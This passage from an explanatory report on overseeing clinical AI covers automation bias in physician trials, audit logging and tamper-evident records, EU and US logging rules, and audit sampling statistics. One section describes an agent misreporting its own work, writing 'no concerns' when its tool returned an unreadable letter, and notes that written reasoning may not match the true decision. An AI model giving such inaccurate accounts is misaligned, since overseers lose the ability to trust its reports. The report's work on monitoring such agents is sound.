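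A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI software in colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found the last figure no better or worse than the first. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after, so the software did not noticeably help them.

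The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days and might have looked less hard on the days without it. The Norwegian figures also have a weakness, because three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. An editorial on a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

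Skill loss from using AI is possible but unproven, at least in colonoscopy, where most of the direct evidence comes from. A hospital can test for it fairly cheaply by switching the AI software off for some sessions and comparing each doctor's detection rate with their rate in earlier years.

### When clinician and AI do better than either alone

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals for oversight. The first is for a person to take over when the AI fails, and the second is for the person to find and override its errors. The third is synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

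Clinicians fairly often do better with AI than without it. Sánchez notes that radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, against 5.0 with standard double reading. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised colonoscopy trials, covering more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. But Zhou's own unit at Stanford saw no benefit in a three-month trial and did not keep the software.

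The evidence on language models is more mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which found that clinicians using a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, study design and type of case, and the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias.

In two trials, physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Access made almost no difference to their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources,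 but again not clearly better than the AI alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy improved a lot, but the study's counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so they would have improved more by always copying it.

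| Study and measure | Clinicians without AI | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: median score for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Chanda and colleagues: dermatology questions answered correctly | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Sivaraman and colleagues: best available sepsis treatment chosen | 47.1% | 31.8% | 56.3% |

The sepsis experiment is the only one of the three in which physicians using the AI did better than both unaided physicians and the AI alone. The AI was good on average but poor in complicated cases, which the researchers deliberately used. When its advice was poor, many physicians adjusted it by one step, for example by giving a little more fluid, and such plans were much more often among the best available. One participant said of the AI, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." The advantage over unaided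 physicians fell just short of statistical significance, so it could be due to chance.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the clinician and the model go wrong on different cases. In Chanda and colleagues' data, the physician's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong in 44 of 736 decisions. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened about 27 times, so there was some overlap in the cases they got wrong. Even so, always picking the better of the two answers would have scored 94%. The physicians scored 82.6%, so most of their remaining errors came from choosing the wrong answer when one of the two was right.

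Sánchez suggests that choosing well is easier in some jobs because the software's output is easier to check. A radiologist can quickly judge a spot that software has marked on a mammogram. When a language model proposes a diagnosis in confident prose, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results. If it is right, tools that let the reviewer check a specific fact would be better. For example, a renewal agent that displays the date and source of the last potassium result is easier to check than one that displays "blood tests normal".

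### Remedies

The most popular remedy for missed errors is to have the AI explain its advice, but early results were discouraging. *AI Consilium* describes a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

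Citations have a similar drawback. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether the listed sources supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians who saw no support in the sources abandoned their answer in two of 25 cases, compared with 15 of 23 for those who thought a source supported the AI. The comparison was not randomised, so some physicians may have judged the sources favourably because the AI had already persuaded them. The result still casts doubt on the idea that linking to sources makes an answer safe.

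Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

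But the step-by-step version was also right more often, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the diagnosis alone. When it was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time, about as often as they followed a wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation (25% to 31%), so the reasoning does not seem to have helped them reject errors. One analysis that adjusted for the AI's accuracy still favoured the step-by-step format. Another, limited to cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, found no significant advantage.

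Radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often when the AI gave a list of five. They followed the top suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, even though showing alternatives sounds like a good way to keep people thinking.

Training of the kind tested in Pakistan is not enough on its own, because physicians who had completed the course still followed bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped, and a hospital would be wrong to drop its training because of this result.

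Another idea is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. All of Chanda and colleagues' physicians did this, and they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI disagreed and was wrong. They might have abandoned more if they had seen the AI's answer first, but the study had no group that did. Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both worked better than conventional resources. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* also cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing, which teaches people to stop and consider other diagnoses, did not reduce errors among medical students.

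When clinicians decide before seeing the AI's output, the hospital has a record of their own judgment. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a clinician agreed with the AI or just deferred to it. But the clinician has to do the whole job every time, which removes most of the time the AI would save.

Changing what the screen shows can help, but the results are hard to predict. Sivaraman and colleagues expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians from the AI's mistakes, so they compared a single recommendation with a list of options to consider and a list of options to avoid. With the single recommendation, 56.3% of decisions were among the best available, compared with 47.9% for options to consider and 42.9% for options to avoid. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose those treatments in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5%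 without the AI. Some participants shown several options complained that the options conflicted, and others wanted to know what to do instead of what not to do.

The most promising remedy so far is to warn clinicians about the specific answer they are reading. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light and an accuracy rating produced by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

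That is a useful gain from a simple addition, but the test may have overstated it. The researchers planted the errors, so the rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. If ChatGPT makes a mistake because a guideline changed last month, the other three models may make the same mistake and turn the light green, and a false green light could be worse than no light. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it does not show which of them helped.

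None of this would do much for the woman whose potassium result is in a scanned letter, because three models reading the same incomplete record would all approve the renewal. Keeping patients like her away from the agent would still protect her better.

### From written cases to real patients

Most of these experiments took place away from patients, so they may overstate the danger of AI errors in some ways and understate it in others. They may overstate it because a doctor reading a written case cannot examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. In a real clinic, a pharmacist or the patient might also notice a bad instruction before it did any harm.

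These studies may also understate how often clinicians miss AI errors. The participants were volunteers who knew that researchers would score their answers, and they usually worked on one case at a time without interruptions. The physicians in the sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per decision. Nobody knows how they would handle the same advice at the end of a night shift, after six months in which the software had been right nearly every day.

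*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to practice because the AI makes suggestions aloud while the physician is still questioning the patient, but the consultations are simulated. Planted errors also limit realism, since researchers choose mistakes that matter clinically and have a clear right answer, while natural ones can be subtler. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 or ChatGPT-4o did, so reviewers may now see errors less often and be less prepared for them.

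Many of the studies also lack a comparison with clinicians working without the AI. In the message simulation, all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts. They missed most of the faulty ones, but replies they wrote themselves in a hurry would have contained some errors too. To choose between the AI with a reviewer and whatever the clinic did before, the board needs error rates for both.

Trials in live care can answer more questions. In the Swedish mammography trial, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screening rounds with AI, compared with 1.76 without it, so screening with AI detected more cancers without missing more. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Sánchez adds that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm, so a lack of strong evidence of harm is weak reassurance.

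Live care also has no list of known errors to check approvals against. A pharmacist who approves 200 renewals in a day without changing any may have missed two errors, or there may have been none to catch. The clinic can find out only by reviewing the information the agent had, what it proposed and what she did.

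## Keeping logs that can be audited

A reviewer can reconstruct an old case only if the software stored the details at the time. Hospital record systems already log who opened which chart and when, but not what an AI received or produced. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format called MedLog, with an entry for each time a model runs. Each entry has fields for the model, the user, the patient, the inputs and outputs, and what happened afterwards. Hospitals in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States have tried it.

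### One entry, field by field

Suppose the invented clinic's agent renews the woman's lisinopril without prior approval, and a pharmacist audits the case five days later. The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Logged entry | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 9:14 | What her record contained at that moment |
| User | Patient's request through the clinic website | Who or what started the process |
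| Versions | Model 4.2, instructions 17 | Which software and settings produced the result |
| Inputs | Lisinopril 20 mg daily; potassium normal on 11 November; letter of 10 February, no readable text | What the agent had, and what it lacked |
| Output | Renew for 90 days | What the agent did |
| Confidence | 97% | Whether a low figure could have served as a warning |
| Staff action | None before the renewal; pharmacist opened the letter on 8 March | Whether anybody looked, and at what |
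| Outcome | Tablets collected on 3 March; potassium high on 8 March; doctor stopped lisinopril | What happened to the patient |

The log must record the inputs as the model received them. A reviewer who opens the woman's chart can read the letter, so the renewal looks reckless, but the log entry shows that the agent received a file with no text.

The age of each input matters too. At an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues logged the time since each patient's last blood test. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the warning model's average risk estimate fell from 0.18 when the last test was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily mistake the falling score for improvement, when it only reflected the lack of a recent test. Checks before launch had found that the age of the test had only a minor effect.

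Recording the time of each case can reveal errors that don't show up in an average. In New York, an Epic model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the log, so this error would have barely changed the overall average.

The staff field should record more than a click. The Vietnamese pilot counted an alert as "handled" if a clinician interacted with it on screen, which includes alerts that were only dismissed and misses those a clinician acted on without touching the screen. Where a pharmacist approves renewals in advance, the log should show whether she opened the letter, because otherwise a careful approval looks the same as a reflexive one.

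A log also needs to include predictions that didn't trigger an alert. The Vietnamese system created an entry only when the model's estimated probability passed 50%, so auditors cannot use its log to find patients whom the model wrongly scored as safe. The Bern system logged every prediction, one per patient every five minutes, and collected 223,840 entries from 212 patients. This takes far more storage, but a log of alerts alone would have left out most of the low scores that exposed the problem with old blood tests.

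### The same entry without its version or outcome

Suppose the vendor released model 4.2 on 1 March, and the previous version had referred every patient with an unreadable letter to a pharmacist. If the log has no version field, the auditor can still see that this renewal was a mistake. But she can't tell whether the update or the clinic's own change to the agent's instructions caused it, or whether a later repair fixed it.

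She also doesn't know which other patients to check. With the version field, she can pull the 1,000 or so renewals that model 4.2 made in its first week. Otherwise, she may have to search back to the day the agent went live. The date helps somewhat, but a vendor may move its customers to a new version gradually.

A product name may refer to different underlying models over time, so the name alone does not always identify the version. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which describes a test system for AI agents, recommends logging both the model name the user requested and the name the provider reported.

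If the log has a version field but doesn't record outcomes, the auditor can judge whether the renewal was reasonable but not whether the patient came to harm. She could look up one patient's later blood tests by hand, but not those of 4,000 patients a month. The clinic could then measure only the agreement rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers judge acceptable, and could not check whether renewals with 97% confidence turn out well 97% of the time.

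Even a recorded outcome may reveal little about its cause. In Bern, doctors ordered a particular blood test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. Noori and colleagues therefore suggest recording how strong each link is. The woman's potassium was already high before the renewal, so the later result does not show how much harm the extra tablets did.

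### Generated text and agents

A conventional risk model usually gives the same score if a reviewer runs it again on the same data, but a language model may not. In San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged repeated runs of a language model that extracted facts from patients' records for reports on sepsis care. Any two runs agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 88.4% on whether a patient had severe sepsis. When asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left the hospital, the model gave conflicting answers for 36.6% of patients.

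The log has to store the text the software produced, the full instructions it was given and any documents it retrieved. For an AI scribe, the log should hold both the draft and the signed note, so that a reviewer can see what the physician corrected. To find anything missing from both versions, the reviewer also needs the recording or a transcript.

The log needs an entry for each step an agent takes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording who or what acted, the inputs, the request sent to each tool and the tool's response. MedLog can link these entries with a shared run number. At the invented clinic, the steps might be searching the medication list, searching the blood tests, searching the letters and renewing the prescription. If the log holds only the renewal, the agent seems to have misjudged the case. The entry for the letters search shows that the search returned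 a file without text and the agent carried on anyway, a fault that needs a different repair.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log rejected plans. These records would show whether the agent had considered sending the request to a pharmacist.

The agent should not write this record itself. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an AI research assistant, assigns this to separate software that observes the agent. It also cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what an agent's log should contain. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet demonstrated MedLog on agents, so a clinic that buys an agent today will probably have to write its own list of log fields into the contract.

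### Why written reasoning is not enough

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be the true explanation for the decision. Citing work by Barez and colleagues, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that such an explanation "has no necessary connection with the truth".

A model reaches its answer through a huge number of calculations, most of which never appear as words. Its written reasoning is also generated text, so it can omit something that changed the answer or include a step that made no difference.

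Suppose the agent wrote, "Reviewed recent results and letters, no concerns," but the tool's response shows that the letter had no readable text. The auditor should believe the tool's response. The agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can help staff decide what to test. If the agent wrote that it treats an unreadable letter as normal, staff could run the same version of the agent repeatedly with and without a readable letter and see whether the result changes.

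### Who holds the log, and who can alter it

The vendor may hold much of this information. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' weaknesses and users know how they apply the models, but nobody sees the whole system. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, recommend that the contract cover access to logs and the hospital's ability to retrieve or delete its data when the contract ends.

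A hospital can also keep its own record. Noori and colleagues suggest capturing each request and response as it passes between the hospital's systems and the model. This works without changes to the vendor's software, but may miss steps that happen inside it.

People should not control what goes into a log that will be used to judge their work. Noori and colleagues warn that staff or developers could reduce the number of recorded harms just by narrowing the rules for what to log.

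*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that separates the agent from both the log and the power to act. The agent drafts an action, such as a referral to a nursing facility. A separate program checks the draft against a time-stamped copy of the patient's data and a fixed set of rules. The checks include whether each claim has a source and whether a named person is responsible. The program can approve the draft, return it for revision, block it or pass it to a person. It logs the evidence, the versions of the rules and the verdict.

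ClinGuard also makes later changes to the log detectable. For each entry it computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one character does, and copies it into the next entry. If somebody edits the potassium result in entry 500, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite every later entry.

An administrator with full access might be able to do so, or could delete the most recent entries. Wu and colleagues therefore want hospitals to send the latest code to an outside witness at regular intervals, use storage that nobody can overwrite, and give the oversight body a read-only copy. These measures protect an entry after the program writes it, but they don't help if the entry was wrong from the start.

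ClinGuard has not yet run in live care, though its authors plan a trial at Duke. In bench tests, checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 656 milliseconds, so checking logs for tampering need not slow a hospital down. The rules caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults planted in drafts for synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 planted in drafts based on hospital records. But the researchers derived those faults from the rules, and no draft reached approval during the tests, partly because the data lacked required forms. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how ClinGuard handles natural errors or drafts it should let through.

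### Privacy, retention and lawsuits

A detailed log is a second store of private medical information. Noori and colleagues recommend protecting it as strictly as the medical record, and storing references to clinical data where possible instead of copies. References save space and limit exposure. But if a laboratory corrects a result, the reference may lead the reviewer to the new value when the model had received the old one, so the hospital needs to keep the earlier version too.

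Reviewers need to know when someone has removed private details from a log before an audit, because a missing letter could have been withheld or never recorded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises distinguishing withheld evidence from evidence the system never captured.

Logs also record how clinicians work, and Santangelo and colleagues caution against indiscriminate surveillance. A pharmacist who thinks her manager is timing her may leave each letter open for 30 seconds without reading it.

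Keeping full logs forever is expensive and increases the damage from a breach. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full detail during pilots and after updates, then only for a sample or for cases that look risky, and keeping summaries for longer. They acknowledge that selecting by risk favours cases that people already recognise as unusual. The woman's renewal had a confidence of 97%, so it might not have been selected.

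In a lawsuit, either side may need the log to show which version of the AI was running, what data it received, what it displayed and what staff did. Santangelo and colleagues warn that missing records can make it hard to prove a defect, negligence or the cause of an injury. A hospital that deletes its logs early to avoid embarrassment may also lose evidence it needs to defend itself.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts order parties to disclose evidence. Member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

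### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to Santangelo and colleagues, these include emergency triage systems and AI-enabled medical devices that need an outside assessment. An AI scribe that only writes up consultations may fall outside both groups.

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article gives a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. It does not require clinical AI logs to include the prompt, the system's confidence or the patient's outcome.

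Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Santangelo and colleagues report that Article 26 also sets a six-month minimum for hospitals and other users. Six months is short for medicine, because if an AI wrongly clears a mammogram and the cancer comes to light 18 months later, the log may have been gone for a year. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose should lead screening programmes to keep their logs longer.

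None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of all three articles without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, including medical devices.

A model already on the market before the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new units. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which may apply to some public hospitals.

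The amendment also requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit certain duties because medical device or other product law already gives equivalent protection. That power covers Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so the Commission could ease the manufacturer's duties without easing the hospital's. A hospital buying a device now should put its logging requirements in the contract instead of relying on the 2028 deadline.

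### Requirements in the United States

US requirements are more scattered. Wu and colleagues match their design to several federal documents. Those closest to a logging rule cover versions and monitoring. Under the FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan, a device maker lists in advance the changes it may later make to its model. In 2025 guidance, the FDA also expects makers of AI-enabled devices to monitor performance throughout the product's life. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security controls that cover audit records.

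The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance adds monitoring by the hospital, but the guidance is voluntary. Wu and colleagues describe no US rule that sets a minimum time for keeping a clinical AI's logs. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, protects patient information in a log, but that protection doesn't require a hospital to keep the log. For now, a US oversight board will largely have to decide what to record and how long to keep it.

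## Choosing which cases to audit, how many and how often

A good log lets a reviewer reconstruct any case, but no board has time to reconstruct them all. Suppose a group of clinics shares the renewal agent, which now renews 10,000 prescriptions a month without prior approval. Twenty of these renewals, or 0.2%, are seriously wrong, but nobody knows that yet. The group has time for 200 reviews a month, which take a pharmacist about 33 hours at ten minutes each.

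### What a clean random sample means

If the pharmacist picks one renewal at random, the chance that it is fine is 0.998, so the chance that 200 are all fine is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 0.67. The audit will therefore find none of the 20 dangerous renewals in about two months out of three, even if the pharmacist never makes a mistake. If errors occur at a rate p, a random sample of n cases contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

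An audit that finds no errors still puts an upper limit on the error rate. The limit is the rate p at which a sample of n cases would have a one-in-twenty chance of containing no errors, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If reviewers find no errors in n random cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true error rate is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, for samples of more than 30. If reviewers find no errors in 200 renewals, the limit is 1.5%, so the agent could still be getting 150 a month wrong.

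To show that the rate is below 0.2%, the pharmacist would need about 1,500 clean cases, or 250 hours of work. An agent with a true rate of exactly 0.2% would get through that many cases without an error only 5% of the time, so an agent needs a rate well below 0.2% to have a good chance of passing. A board that wants 99% confidence would replace the 3 with 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

Common errors are much easier to measure than rare ones. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics and found harmful AI advice in 7.8% (95% confidence interval 6.5% to 9.3%). The margin of error for such an estimate is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of reviews. By that formula, measuring the agent's 0.2% rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 7,700 reviews,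 or more than three years of audits at 200 a month.

All of this assumes that each case is separate evidence. The sepsis model scores a patient 96 times a day, so 200 consecutive scores from one ward might come from a handful of patients. A safer method is to pick patients at random and review everything the software did for each.

Reading the whole case also reveals errors made before the AI reached an acceptable diagnosis. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave several AI systems the evidence from past cases in stages. On cases from a Chinese teaching hospital, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. A reviewer who checked only the final diagnoses would have missed these decisions.

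### Looking where errors are likely

Reviewers find more errors if they start with suspicious cases. A *trigger* is a sign in the record that marks a case for review, such as an abnormal blood result. For renewals, triggers might include a letter with no readable text, an overdue blood test or an emergency visit within a week.

Suppose the triggers flag 500 of the month's 10,000 renewals, including 12 of the 20 errors. If the pharmacist reviews 200 flagged cases, her sample will contain 4.8 errors on average (200 × 12/500), compared with 0.4 in 200 cases drawn at random from all renewals. Her chance of drawing none of the 12 is about one in 500.

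Pathologists have seen a similar difference in practice. AHRQ's *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors* summarises a 2008 study from a single institution. Second readings of nearly 7,500 randomly chosen cases found 27 major errors, about one per 280 cases. A focused review of 380 cases from five specialties then found 12, or one per 32. Two of the five specialties had none, so even an informed guess about where errors lie can be partly wrong.

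The choice of trigger strongly affects which cases an audit catches. A trigger for low confidence would have missed the woman with high potassium, but one for unreadable letters would have caught her case. Waiting for staff to report problems works even less well. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review in which voluntary reporting found about 4% as many harmful events as trigger-based review.

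As with sepsis alerts, many flags will be false alarms when errors are rare. *RadCoT* describes a method for finding mistakes in radiology reports. It tests the method on a collection with many errors and projects that a smaller share of flags would be correct in ordinary practice. In the renewal example, 488 of the 500 flags are false alarms, yet the triggers are still very useful.

### Why the unflagged cases need a sample too

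The flagged cases have an error rate of 2.4%. If the board took that as the agent's overall rate, it would expect 240 dangerous renewals a month instead of 20. If it looked only at errors among flagged cases, it would count 12 dangerous renewals and miss the other eight. The board can't use the flagged sample to work out how many errors the triggers missed.

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have long had to choose which cases to recheck. The CDC, the US public health agency, notes that a laboratory needs to rescreen a random selection of its cases to measure its rate of missed abnormalities accurately, whereas some published studies looked only at high-risk patients. New York State's Wadsworth Center (2016) requires laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the slides each technologist has called negative. The selection must be random and include women at higher risk.

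Audits triggered by flags or complaints can miss many critical failures, as happened with a German chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) had a separate AI model rate all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days. Experts reviewed the conversations that the model flagged or users complained about, and confirmed five critical failures. Neurologists then read a random 100 of the 1,803 conversations that the model had rated "good" and found four more critical failures.

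At a rate of four in 100, there would be about 72 critical failures among the "good" conversations, although the confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, or roughly 29 to 177 failures. The two methods also found different problems. Three of the five flagged failures involved users with suicidal thoughts, while all four in the random sample were factual errors, such as recommending an unsuitable drug for dementia. An automated rater can easily pass an answer that recommends the wrong drug if it is calm and fluent.

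To combine two samples into one rate, reviewers weight each case by the number of cases it stands for. If a group contains N cases and the reviewers read n of them, each reviewed case stands for N/n. With x errors found in each group, the estimate is:

estimated errors = (N₁/n₁) × x₁ + (N₂/n₂) × x₂

Dividing by the total number of cases gives the overall rate. Suppose the clinics pay for 200 extra reviews one month, and the pharmacist finds five errors among the flagged cases and none among the others.

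| Group | Renewals | Reviewed | Each stands for | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 200 | 47.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | | 5 | 12.5, or 0.125% |

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it would average 20 over many repeated audits, but a single month's estimate can be far off. In about five months out of six, the unflagged sample will contain no errors, and the estimate will usually be too low. If the sample contains one error, the estimated total rises from 12.5 to 60. The board should therefore combine several months of results before it reports a rate.

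Each case also has to belong to exactly one group. Lange and colleagues warn against adding their two counts, because the samples came from differently defined groups. The "good" conversations and those sent for review total at most 2,027, so at least eight of the 2,035 conversations were in neither group.

A board that wants to find correctable errors should review mostly flagged cases. If it wants to estimate the overall error rate, it will get the most precise estimate by giving each group a share of the reviews proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of cases in the group and p is the group's error rate. With 400 reviews, this means about 90 flagged and 310 unflagged cases. The board won't know the true error rates in advance, but it can use rough estimates from earlier audits.

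Checking the same number of cases from every group can give a much less accurate estimate than checking more cases from larger groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compared the two methods on a general exam for AI models, with questions grouped by the model's confidence. With 200 human-checked answers, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks and 2.46 when larger groups got more.

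### Letting an AI rate every case first

A second AI model can rate all 10,000 renewals cheaply, but the board should not rely on its ratings alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes using such ratings to get more information from a small human sample. Suppose the AI rates 1% of all renewals as seriously wrong. Pharmacists then check a random 1,000 and find two that are seriously wrong, where the AI had marked ten. The AI's rate was 0.8 percentage points too high in the sample, so the board subtracts 0.8 points from the AI's overall rate of 1% and estimates that 0.2% of all renewals are seriously wrong.

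The saving depends on how well the AI's ratings predict the human ones, which R² measures on a scale from 0 to 1. If a board would need n* human reviews without the AI, and the AI rates N cases, Kim's formula reduces to:

human reviews needed = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

If AI ratings predict human ratings with an R² of 0.7, 65 human reviews combined with 2,000 AI-rated cases give the same precision as 200 human reviews alone. Rating more cases with the AI hardly reduces the number of human reviews further, because that number can never fall below 60, which is the 200 reviews needed without the AI (n*) multiplied by (1 − R²).

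A high R² is hard to reach when errors are rare. The triggers in the renewal example have an R² of about 0.01, because nearly all their flags are false alarms and they miss eight errors. If the pharmacist sampled all cases at the same rate, using the flags would save her about 1% of the reviews needed to estimate the overall error rate, even though the flags make errors twelve times easier to find.

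Kim's method also needs a pilot study to estimate R², and the estimate may not hold for other tasks. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication.

### When the reviewer is wrong

So far we have assumed that the pharmacist makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that she recognises 70% of serious errors and wrongly flags 2% of sound renewals. Her random sample of 200 contains 0.4 serious errors on average, of which she finds 0.28. She also wrongly flags about four of the 199.6 sound renewals, which is about 14 false alarms for every serious error she finds.

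Her reports would put the error rate at 2.1%, more than ten times the true figure. The board can correct for this if it knows how often she is wrong:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (2.136% − 2%) / (70% − 2%), or 0.2%. But the correction is fragile. If her false alarm rate were 2.2% and the board still assumed 2%, the corrected rate would be about 0.5%. In a month when she judged only three renewals to be wrong, the formula would give a negative error rate.

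Among flagged cases, the same pharmacist finds 3.4 real errors and reports 3.9 false ones, so nearly half of the errors she reports are real. A second person can check seven or eight reported errors in an afternoon. This check removes many false alarms but doesn't catch the errors she missed, so some of the cases she passed should also go to a second reviewer.

The rule of three also gives too low a limit when reviewers miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the search was before being reassured by a count of zero. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors has in effect searched only 140 of the 200 cases, so the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1.5% to about 2.1%.

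### Pass marks and their two mistakes

A board needs to decide before launch how many confirmed errors it will tolerate in a sample. Otherwise, people who like the tool can find a reason to forgive a bad month. Whatever limit it sets, the board may fail a tool that is good enough or pass one that is not. Suppose the clinics accept an error rate of 0.2% and consider 1% unacceptable.

| Sample | Tool passes with | Chance of failing a tool at 0.2% | Chance of passing a tool at 1% |
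|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | No errors | 33% | 13% |
| 200 | At most 1 error | 6% | 40% |
| 1,000 | At most 5 errors | 2% | 7% |

Changing the pass mark at a given sample size makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. Only a larger sample reduces both.

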